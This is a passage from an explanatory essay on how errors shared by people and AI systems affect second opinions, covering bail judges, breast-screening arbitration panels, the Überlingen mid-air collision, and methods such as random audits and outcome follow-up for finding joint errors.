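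A correct answer from one model is also of little use if nobody can tell which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

Multiple-choice tests may make joint errors look rarer than they are. When Chen gave a group of models graduate-level science questions with answer options, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. Without the options, every model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. This difference is partly expected, because when many models choose from a few options, one will often guess correctly. Doctors making a diagnosis don't get a list that is sure to include the right answer, so the figure without options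 is probably more relevant to their work.

Choosing a second model from a different developer seems to help less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues used signals inside the models to measure how often two models both accepted the same false claim. With one way of reading these signals, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the rate rose slightly even though the correlation fell. This is because a lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, while the first depends entirely on how accurate the models are.

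More accurate models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues found that these models' errors overlap more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models.

In this respect, people still seem to be a better second opinion on an AI model's answer than another model is. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI, and 0.60 between those of two AI models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to make models err differently from people by prompting them to anticipate human mistakes, argue against the obvious view or rely on different information, but their forecasting errors mostly remained positively correlated with people's.

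### When there is no right answer, or the question is wrong

All these calculations need an answer key, and some keys are debatable. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, but those people were often divided, so a model could be "wrong" while agreeing with 45 of them. In the study of research pitches, the key came from the records of academic institutions, and institutions can also misjudge an idea.

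For Parker's patient with the small lung clot, the choice between blood thinners and monitoring may depend on how much the patient fears another bleed. If it does, Parker and the system could disagree without either having made an error. They could also agree on a treatment that the patient would have refused. Nobody can calculate a joint error rate for such decisions without first choosing a standard, such as the patient's informed preference or the range of treatments that specialists would accept. A stricter standard will count more of the same decisions as joint errors.

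Sometimes both parties give a good answer to the wrong question. Knight and Leveson considered whether a flawed specification could explain their results, but thought it unlikely because an earlier experiment had exposed the specification's ambiguities. If the specification had contained a serious mistake, though, all 27 programs and the reference program could have followed it, and the tests would have shown no failure.

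The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose Parker's patient is short of breath because of heart failure, and the clot is incidental. A careful discussion about blood thinners could then lead to a sensible decision about the clot while the heart failure goes untreated.

Some of the 145 cancers that both sides missed in Seoul may be milder cases of this problem. The radiologists and the software judged whether a mammogram showed cancer, but the patient needed to know whether she had it. For some of these women, "nothing suspicious on this image" may have been a correct reading, and finding the tumour took a different kind of examination.

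## Settling a disagreement

When a person and a system give different answers, something still has to happen to the patient, the defendant or the aircraft. There are five main rules for deciding what:

- The person's view stands, as at the Nairobi clinics.
- The system's view stands, as when a collision warning tells airline pilots to climb or descend.
- A second person breaks the tie.
- A panel decides, as in German and British breast screening.
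- The person in charge takes the safer of the two actions, no matter who favoured it.

Asking a second person or a panel to arbitrate takes time and staff. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how likely each side is to be right.

### Who is probably right

Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and a system gets 95% right, and that their errors are independent. The doctor alone is right in 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of cases, and the system alone is right in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. So they disagree in 23% of cases, and the doctor is right in 4/23 of those, or about 17%.

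Comparing the odds gives the same answer. The doctor's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the system's are 19 to 1, so the doctor is right in 4/(4 + 19) of disagreements. This method is useful because a doctor's odds vary from case to case. If she is right 98% of the time when she feels certain, her odds in those cases are 49 to 1, and she is right in 49/(49 + 19), or 72%, of the disagreements. She can therefore be justified in overriding a system that is more accurate overall, but she needs a reason specific to the case, such as knowing that the record contains another patient's results.

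When their errors are correlated, the less accurate party is right in a smaller share of disagreements. With a correlation of 0.3, the doctor and the system disagree in only 18% of cases, and the doctor is right in 8% of those. The system is still right 15 percentage points more often overall, and that gap comes entirely from the cases where they disagree, which are now fewer.

In practice, nobody has such exact figures. The system's 95% may come from a different hospital, or from easier patients than the one in the room.

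### Letting the person's view stand: judges and bail

Giving people the last word improves decisions if they override the system mainly when it is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well bail judges in a large American city do this. The judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm gives them a risk score and a recommendation. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

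Two problems make it hard to tell whether these overrides were wise. First, a lenient judge will see more misconduct just because she releases more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Second, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the outcomes of similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

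At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% beat it. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin.

The best judges would be hard to identify in advance. They had about as much experience as the others, similar politics and similar override rates, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing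 the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Overrides have had mixed effects in other courts. In one experiment that *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from the control group's. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes how judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. In Virginia, by contrast, judges often didn't follow a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences.

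The rule that the person's view stands can work well for some people and badly for most of their colleagues. A court that wants to keep the rule could at least tell each judge how her overrides have turned out.

### Peers, deference and second opinions

If most people override badly, why not let the system have the final say? The philosophical debate about this starts from disagreements between people. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well placed to judge a question. On the equal-weight view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should give the peer's opinion as much weight as their own and become less confident.

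Kempt and Nagel (2021) write in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to look for more evidence. They argue that an AI system is not a peer because it can't take responsibility for a mistake, respond to a doctor's reasons, or give its own in a form that she can challenge. But the system may be too accurate to ignore, and the doctor then has to justify rejecting an opinion that she can't question.

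Kempt and Nagel compare this to a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the doctor must not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. They propose a "rule of disagreement" for AI. If the system confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she can go ahead, but if it contradicts her, another physician must give an opinion.

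The example is more convincing about responsibility than about accuracy. If the colleague was right 19 times out of 20, the diagnosis is still probably right. The claim that AI can't exchange reasons is also out of date, since a language model can now give reasons and answer objections. However, those reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and it may change its answer too easily when challenged.

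In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge a loophole. A doctor could look at the system's diagnosis first and adjust her own to match, so that no disagreement appears. They propose software that responds only after she has committed to her own diagnosis, and they also appeal to professional ethics.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying too, since two parties can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence. They argue that if an unexplained disagreement requires another doctor, so does an unexplained agreement, and the AI would then save no time. This goes too far, because agreements are much more reliable than the doctor's answers in disagreements. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 95%, an answer that both parties give is right 98.7% of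 the time, while the doctor's answer in a disagreement is right 17% of the time. Another doctor's time is therefore much better spent on the disagreements. Correlated errors make agreement less reassuring, which is a reason to check some of the agreed cases, but not all of them.

In a later paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) leave the final decision to the physician. She has a "prerogative to be wrong", since only she can take responsibility, but she must give reasons for rejecting a reasonable suggestion. They also distinguish real disagreements from plain mistakes by either side, which suggests that an easy first step under any of the five rules is to look for a mistake before calling anyone else.

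Pozzi and colleagues criticise all the main positions, including some philosophers' view that a doctor should defer to a system that is more accurate than she is. They argue that claims of superior accuracy are often inflated, and that a treatment decision also depends on things accuracy doesn't capture, such as what the patient says about living with the illness.

They complain that guidelines let people overrule a system without saying when to do so. They cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which a person overruled a computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries.

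Waiting for a second opinion could harm the patient, because treatment for a lung clot works only if it starts promptly. The second doctor might also give Parker a third recommendation, such as a drug that dissolves the clot.

These objections show that each rule sometimes fails, but they don't show that a hospital should have no rule. Pozzi and colleagues accept that deferring, overruling or asking a colleague can each sometimes be right. A doctor on a night shift still needs to know what to do when the situation is unclear, and a default with exceptions for urgent cases would meet much of their criticism. The problem of a third opinion mostly disappears for yes-or-no questions, because the colleague has to agree with one side or the other.

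### A second person breaks the tie

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid confirmation tree, a rule much like Kempt and Nagel's. A person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten existing datasets, which contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The questions included whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was fake and whether an offender would be rearrested. The researchers simulated the tie-breaks by taking two people who had answered the same question without AI and using the second person's answer whenever the first disagreed with the AI.

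The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The overall difference was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It came from how each method settled disagreements:

| | Share of all cases | Tie-breaker was right | Advised person was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person wrong, AI right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| First person right, AI wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

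People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, backed the AI twice as often when it was right. But they rejected its wrong answers less than half the time, probably because questions an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

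About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements. Tie-breakers settled about 21 of these correctly (0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13), compared with about 17 or 18 for people who received advice. Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 correctly. On these rounded averages, tie-breakers did better than advised people but no better than the AI alone, although the comparison varied between datasets.

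Berger and colleagues give a formula for the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *s* is the accuracy of the AI, it is:

*hs* + *h*(1 − *s*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*sh*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI. To model advice, the researchers replace the last *h* in the second term with the chance that the person rejects wrong advice, and the last *h* in the third with the chance that the person accepts right advice.

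Suppose each person is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate. The last column uses the average rates from the ten datasets, and the rates in any particular job would differ.

| How disagreements are settled | Accuracy if all errors are independent | Accuracy with the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| First person's answer always stands | 80% | 80% |
| First person decides after seeing the advice | n/a | 84.5% |
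| AI's answer always stands | 90% | 90% |
| Second person breaks the tie | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| Majority of three further people decides | 95.3% | n/a |

The tree beats the AI alone if errors are independent, but does slightly worse with the measured rates. The advantage in the middle column depends on the tie-breaker being as good at disputed cases as at ordinary ones, which is unlikely.

Even with independent errors, the tree beats the AI alone only if the square of a person's odds of being right is greater than the AI's odds. For people with odds of 4 to 1, the limit is 16 to 1, or an AI accuracy of about 94%. With the 95% system from the earlier example, adding a tie-breaker would reduce accuracy to 94.4%. A hospital might still want a person to approve every decision for the sake of accountability, but it should know that accuracy will be slightly lower.

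The tree did worst where people had little skill. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a human tie-breaker was hardly better than chance. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations or similar extras. The tree was better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three, and all three used the hotel reviews.

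The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters a great deal. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers ranked people by their accuracy without it. The weakest third did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about one point worse in a tree with a weak one. Even the strongest third gained about six points from a strong tie-breaker. This supports reserving senior doctors for disputed cases, which may be common, since between a fifth and a half of cases in the datasets needed a tie-breaker.

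Real tie-breakers would usually know that a case was disputed, and perhaps which answer came from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of this knowledge. Four French radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the reviewer's odds of making a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. Reviewers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the AI or a radiologist had made the marks (19.1% compared with 13.6%).

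This extra scrutiny also led the reviewers to dismiss 13 correct marks by the AI, and it did not make up for the AI's many false alarms. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

The tree also means that the doctor who examined the patient loses the final say if the tie-breaker sides with the AI, though a person still approves every decision.

### A panel decides: British breast screening

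Two people read every mammogram in the British screening programme. At some centres a panel settles their disagreements, and at others it also reviews the cases that both readers want to recall for more tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing the second reader with software from Google. They used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs drawn from 22 professional readers arbitrated 8,732 cases and could see both earlier opinions.

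The researchers had more than three years of follow-up, so they knew which women later developed cancer. This allowed them to compare the panel with the more cautious rule of recalling every woman whom either the first reader or the AI found suspicious:

| First reader and AI | Recall if either is suspicious | Panel decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of 352 women whose cancer the original screening found | 99.1% | 92.3% |
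| Recalled, of 136 women diagnosed between screening rounds | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Recalled, of 235 women diagnosed at the next round | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Recalled, of 44,879 women without cancer | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The AI seemed able to spot some cancers years early, but the arbitration panels rejected most of those warnings. After arbitration, the first reader and the AI together did about as well as two human readers. They recalled 49.2% of the women who had cancer or later developed it, compared with 48.0% for the two human readers, and they recalled slightly fewer women without cancer.

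The panels are hard to blame for this. They rightly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, including 13 whose cancers the original screening had found. For each of these women, the panels spared about 25 others an unnecessary recall. Of all the cases they arbitrated, 93% involved no cancer.

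Some of the 93 warnings were also less useful than they look. Warren and colleagues could check the location of the cancer for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the right place for 24 of them, and both right and wrong places for 20. For another 36, it had marked only wrong places, so the panel had no good reason to believe it. The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one of the cancers. Panels could often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not use. An abnormality that hasn't changed in three years is less worrying, though in these cases the reassurance may have been false.

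Replacing the second reader cut the number of individual readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the software couldn't process, but extra arbitrations offset part of the saving. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

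Better information might help panels more than a different voting rule would. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier mammograms, showing its confidence in each mark, and telling readers how past cases turned out. They also mention sending women straight for further tests when the AI is very confident, which would let the AI's result stand in a small group of cases.

### Taking the safer action

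In the British data, recalling a woman whenever either party suspected cancer would have recalled about 117 more women with current or later cancers than the panels did, but also about 3,860 more without cancer, or 33 for each one with it. The women without cancer would have faced worry and further tests, possibly including a biopsy. Some of the 117 might not have benefited, because their tumours may have been too small to find at the time.

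The safer action can be right even when whoever recommends it is probably wrong. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example suspects an infection, the system disagrees, and half of such patients have one. If each is as accurate for patients with the infection as for those without it, the doctor has a 17% chance of being right. But if missing an infection is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, the test is worthwhile whenever the chance of infection is above about 2%, so the doctor should order it.

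The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of such patients have the infection, the chance that the doctor is right falls to about 0.2%, and the test is no longer worthwhile. So the rule "test if either is suspicious" may suit an emergency department better than a screening programme.

The rule also works only if one action is clearly safer, such as repeating a measurement or holding back a drug for an hour. For Parker's patient, neither treatment nor monitoring is clearly safer. Bail decisions have a similar problem, because detaining a defendant may protect the public but can cause an innocent person to lose a job or a home. In such cases, calling one option "safe" hides the decision about whose harm counts most.

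### No time to arbitrate: the Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend if a collision is close. It can't fly the aircraft, so in this respect it is decision support.

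The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but their TCAS issued an instruction to climb. *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, an appendix to the report, includes some of what the crew said in the last minute. One crew member said, "It says 'climb'". Another said, "He is guiding us down", apparently meaning the controller. The Tupolev's crew kept descending. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* recounts that the Boeing's crew, meanwhile, followed their own TCAS instruction to descend.

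When both aircraft carry TCAS, it coordinates its instructions so that one climbs while the other descends. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that a pilot who follows the controller in the opposite direction completely defeats this logic. The collision happened when the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. It would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and it probably would not have happened if both had put the controller first. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890, so if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev should have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

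The guidance at the time was contradictory. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the TCAS Pilot's Guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as giving priority to the controller. It adds that Japan had asked for a clear rule after a near-collision between two of its airliners in 2001, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS precedence in November 2003.

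The rule now depends on how far the danger has developed. *ACAS Bulletin 22* tells pilots to obey the controller until the collision avoidance system issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, and then to follow the advisory immediately. The British version of the regulation, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires this even if the controller has said the opposite, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Under *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible for avoiding a collision. Pilots therefore keep final authority, but they have very little discretion when the controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory.

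This rule makes sense partly because pilots have only seconds to act, so no one can call a second controller. The question is also narrow, and the machine has better information about it. FlightGlobal notes that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate. Each pilot's safety depends on what the other pilot does, so a predictable rule is more valuable than individual judgment.

Most medical disagreements lack these features. A doctor usually has at least a few minutes, and she may have important information that the system doesn't have. Hospitals can still copy the practice of agreeing on a rule before an emergency. For a suspected lung clot, for example, the rule could be to call a senior doctor if one can answer within ten minutes, and otherwise to let the treating doctor decide and record her reasons.

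## When both the person and the system are wrong

A hospital can use disagreements between the doctor and the system to identify cases to look at again. When both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to flag or resolve, and the doctor may feel more confident than before.

In one experiment, 109 physicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They answered alone first, then at least two weeks later with an AI's answer and explanation. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sorted the 1,508 readings by who had been right at first:

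| First answers | Readings | Physician later changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Only the physician right | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Only the AI right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Both wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |

When both the physician and the system were wrong, the physicians kept the wrong answer in 131 of 150 readings. These shared mistakes made up about a third of the errors that remained at the end. In Rosenbacke's earlier study of ear infections, they made up two-thirds, and almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed.

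*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, with and without AI. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own mistaken one, and they were generally more confident when the two matched.

This isn't a reason for doctors to distrust agreement in general. The physicians in the melanoma study changed 77 answers that the AI had agreed with, and 58 of those answers had been right. Some of these changes may just be inconsistency, given the two-week gap. A useful remedy has to identify the cases where the doctor and the AI agree but are likely to be wrong, or bring in evidence that neither had.

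Hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to her own is not enough to keep them from making the same mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), but doctors who never saw the AI's diagnosis also made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the shared errors would probably have happened without the doctor seeing the AI's diagnosis.

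### Flagging uncertainty and unfamiliar cases

The system can show a warning when its confidence in an answer is low, or when a case is unlike those in its training data. Because the warning doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion, it can appear even when the doctor agrees with the system.

Warning people that both they and the system may be wrong works best when the system can detect what makes a case hard. Dense breast tissue, for example, can hide a tumour but is itself visible on a mammogram. Software that warned of dense tissue could prompt an ultrasound even when neither the software nor the radiologist had seen anything suspicious.

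A system can be wrong and still report high confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which one question began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI player answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ.

A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often it gives the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people on a graduate course who had asked OpenAI's models difficult science questions, repeating each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and in 48% of those that answer was wrong. These cases made up about 70% of all its wrong answers, so a flag that appeared only when agreement fell below 80% would have missed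 most of them.

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones get far more of these questions right. However, Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check of newer Claude models. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4.1 but about as accurate, so changes in its answers were a more useful warning.

Checking for unfamiliar cases can also miss errors that the person and the system share. A mammogram with an invisible tumour may look like thousands of normal mammograms in the training data, in which case nothing in the image would lead the software or the radiologist to treat it as unusual.

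### Asking a third source

A different kind of test is the most promising third source, because it can supply information that neither the person nor the system had. In Seoul, other examinations found the second breast cancers, 145 in all, that both the radiologists and the AI had missed. Jung and colleagues note that South Korean hospitals commonly do an ultrasound along with the mammogram. Major guidelines don't broadly recommend adding ultrasound for breast cancer survivors, because nobody has shown that it helps them live longer.

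Another person with the same information may not help much, because cases that defeat the system are often hard for people too. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) tested this with questions about confidentiality agreements. The AI was right on 88.7% of them. On the ones it got wrong, experts scored only 34.2% (on a measure where 100% is perfect). Even if someone could have sent the experts exactly the cases the AI got wrong, the combined score would have been:

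88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%

The experts may have been better than this suggests, since the study suspects that some of the hardest cases had unreliable reference answers.

#### Two AIs and a team of trivia players

Gor and colleagues' tournament, with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, shows what a second AI can add. For part of each match, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

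| | Right |
|---|---|
| Team before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Team or at least one of its AIs | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The final score is slightly above the share of questions that anyone answered correctly at first. This was possible because a team could give a new answer after discussion. When everyone was initially wrong, the team still found the right answer in 5.5% of cases.

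When teams revised an answer and cited agreement between the two AIs as their reason, they were right every time. But Gor and colleagues report that when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. These findings are hard to reconcile. A researcher identified the teams' reasons from video recordings, so the first finding may leave out teams that followed the AIs without saying so.

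The second AI was much less useful when the first repeated the team's mistake. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

Agreement between AIs was probably unusually informative here because the questions were open-ended. Two AIs that both misidentify the subject of an artwork will rarely give the same wrong answer by chance, whereas two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a clot, always match.

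#### When a second model adds information

A third model is useful only if it disagrees with the shared answer more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a doctor and a system are wrong in 6% of the cases where they agree, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. The table shows what a third opinion would add.

| Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Agreed answer is wrong, if it objects | Agreed answer is wrong, if it doesn't |
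|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 30% | 5% | 28% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 53% | 0.7% |

The model in the first row adds nothing, although it would be right on about 90% of these cases. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a second model. A hospital would do better to test candidates on past cases where its doctors and its current system were both wrong.

A second system from another company can't be relied on to catch the error. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and all seven passed only one. The set included 11 multiple-choice cases, and on 7 of those, at least five systems chose the same wrong option. The cases were deliberately hard, so systems would fail together less often in ordinary practice, but hard cases are where a second opinion matters most.

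Models with different names can also be nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between them.

### Auditing agreed cases at random

Hospitals naturally investigate disagreements, but checking only those makes both the person and the system look more accurate than they are. If the Seoul hospital had investigated only the 104 cancers on which the AI and the radiologists disagreed, and assumed that both were right whenever they agreed, it would have known of 309 cancers and concluded that the AI found 88% of them and the radiologists 79%. The true figures were 60% and 54%.

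Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this problem discrepant resolution. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on it. One solution is to also apply the deciding test to a random sample of the cases where both sides agreed. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* traces this idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier.

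The size of the sample depends on how rare joint errors are. If a fraction *r* of agreed cases are wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For an error rate of 1%, this reaches 95% at 299 audits.

| Agreed cases that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a clinic audited 299 cases and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. At five audits a week, this would take more than a year. Measuring the rate takes much longer than detecting that errors exist. The clinic would need about 1,500 audits to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point. To detect reliably that the rate had doubled from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 audits before the change and 2,300 after.

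These figures assume that the auditor always recognises an error. An auditor who reads the same notes or looks at the same image may miss the same errors. If she catches only half of the errors, the clinic needs 598 audits instead of 299. If she also faults 1% of the sound decisions, about two-thirds of the errors she reports won't be real. Auditing a few cases with a decisive test is better than auditing many with another opinion, but such tests may be expensive or invasive, and few people would agree to a biopsy of healthy-looking tissue for an audit.

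Random audits also help very few of the patients affected. If 100 of a clinic's 10,000 agreed decisions are wrong, 299 random audits will find about three of them. Auditing the most suspicious cases would find more, but the results would not show how common errors are overall. A clinic could do both if it kept the two sets of results separate.

### Following up outcomes

Errors sometimes come to light without an audit. Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Each of these cancers got through the whole screening process, whoever was involved.

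Sweden's MASAI trial used this measure to test AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and also marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results:

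| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. It is still uncertain whether AI lowers the rate, because the difference is only about 11 cancers between groups of roughly 53,000 women each.

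The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance. This measure can be misleading, because it rises when screening finds extra cancers that would never have caused symptoms, even if this prevents no interval cancers. In MASAI, though, the share improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are more likely to be harmless.

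#### Cancers that nobody could have seen

An interval cancer isn't necessarily a mistake, because some tumours grow quickly after the screening and dense tissue hides others. Radiologists go back to the original mammograms to find out how many were visible.

In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, three Norwegian radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms for 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. They found an obvious sign of cancer in 8, a subtle one in 10 and only non-specific signs in 9. The other 19 had nothing at the site that would have justified further tests. Doctors diagnosed 17 of those 19 more than a year after the screening, so some of the tumours may have been tiny or absent at the time.

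A Swiss review found a higher proportion. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed 90 normal mammograms with those of women who later had interval cancers, and did not tell the reviewers where the tumours were. The reviewers saw nothing that called for further investigation in the mammograms for 82 (69%) of the 119 cancers that the AI could also analyse.

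In Subelack and colleagues' figures, the AI gave a score of 50 or more out of 100 to 13.4% of these 82 women, whose cancers were invisible, and to the same share of women without cancer in the comparison data. This gives little support to their suggestion that AI can detect a raised risk even in some of the 82. The AI did much better on the other 37 cancers, scoring 51% of them at 50 or more.

Outcome follow-up picks up both errors that a better reader could have avoided and cancers that no reader could have found on a mammogram. Better reading could reduce the errors, but finding those cancers calls for a different test or more frequent screening. Subelack and colleagues note that shorter screening intervals or MRI would mean more work, higher costs and a greater burden on the women.

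Follow-up is also slow, and it never reveals some joint errors. If a doctor and a system both recommend treating a harmless growth, the patient recovers and the case looks like a success. The same problem affects any treatment decision where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If Parker gives her patient blood thinners and no further clot forms, the outcome doesn't show whether the patient needed them.

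### Estimating joint errors from patterns of agreement

If audits are expensive and outcomes are slow to appear, it would be convenient to estimate the number of joint errors from agreements and disagreements alone. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and cast the net again. If a fifth of the second catch have tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

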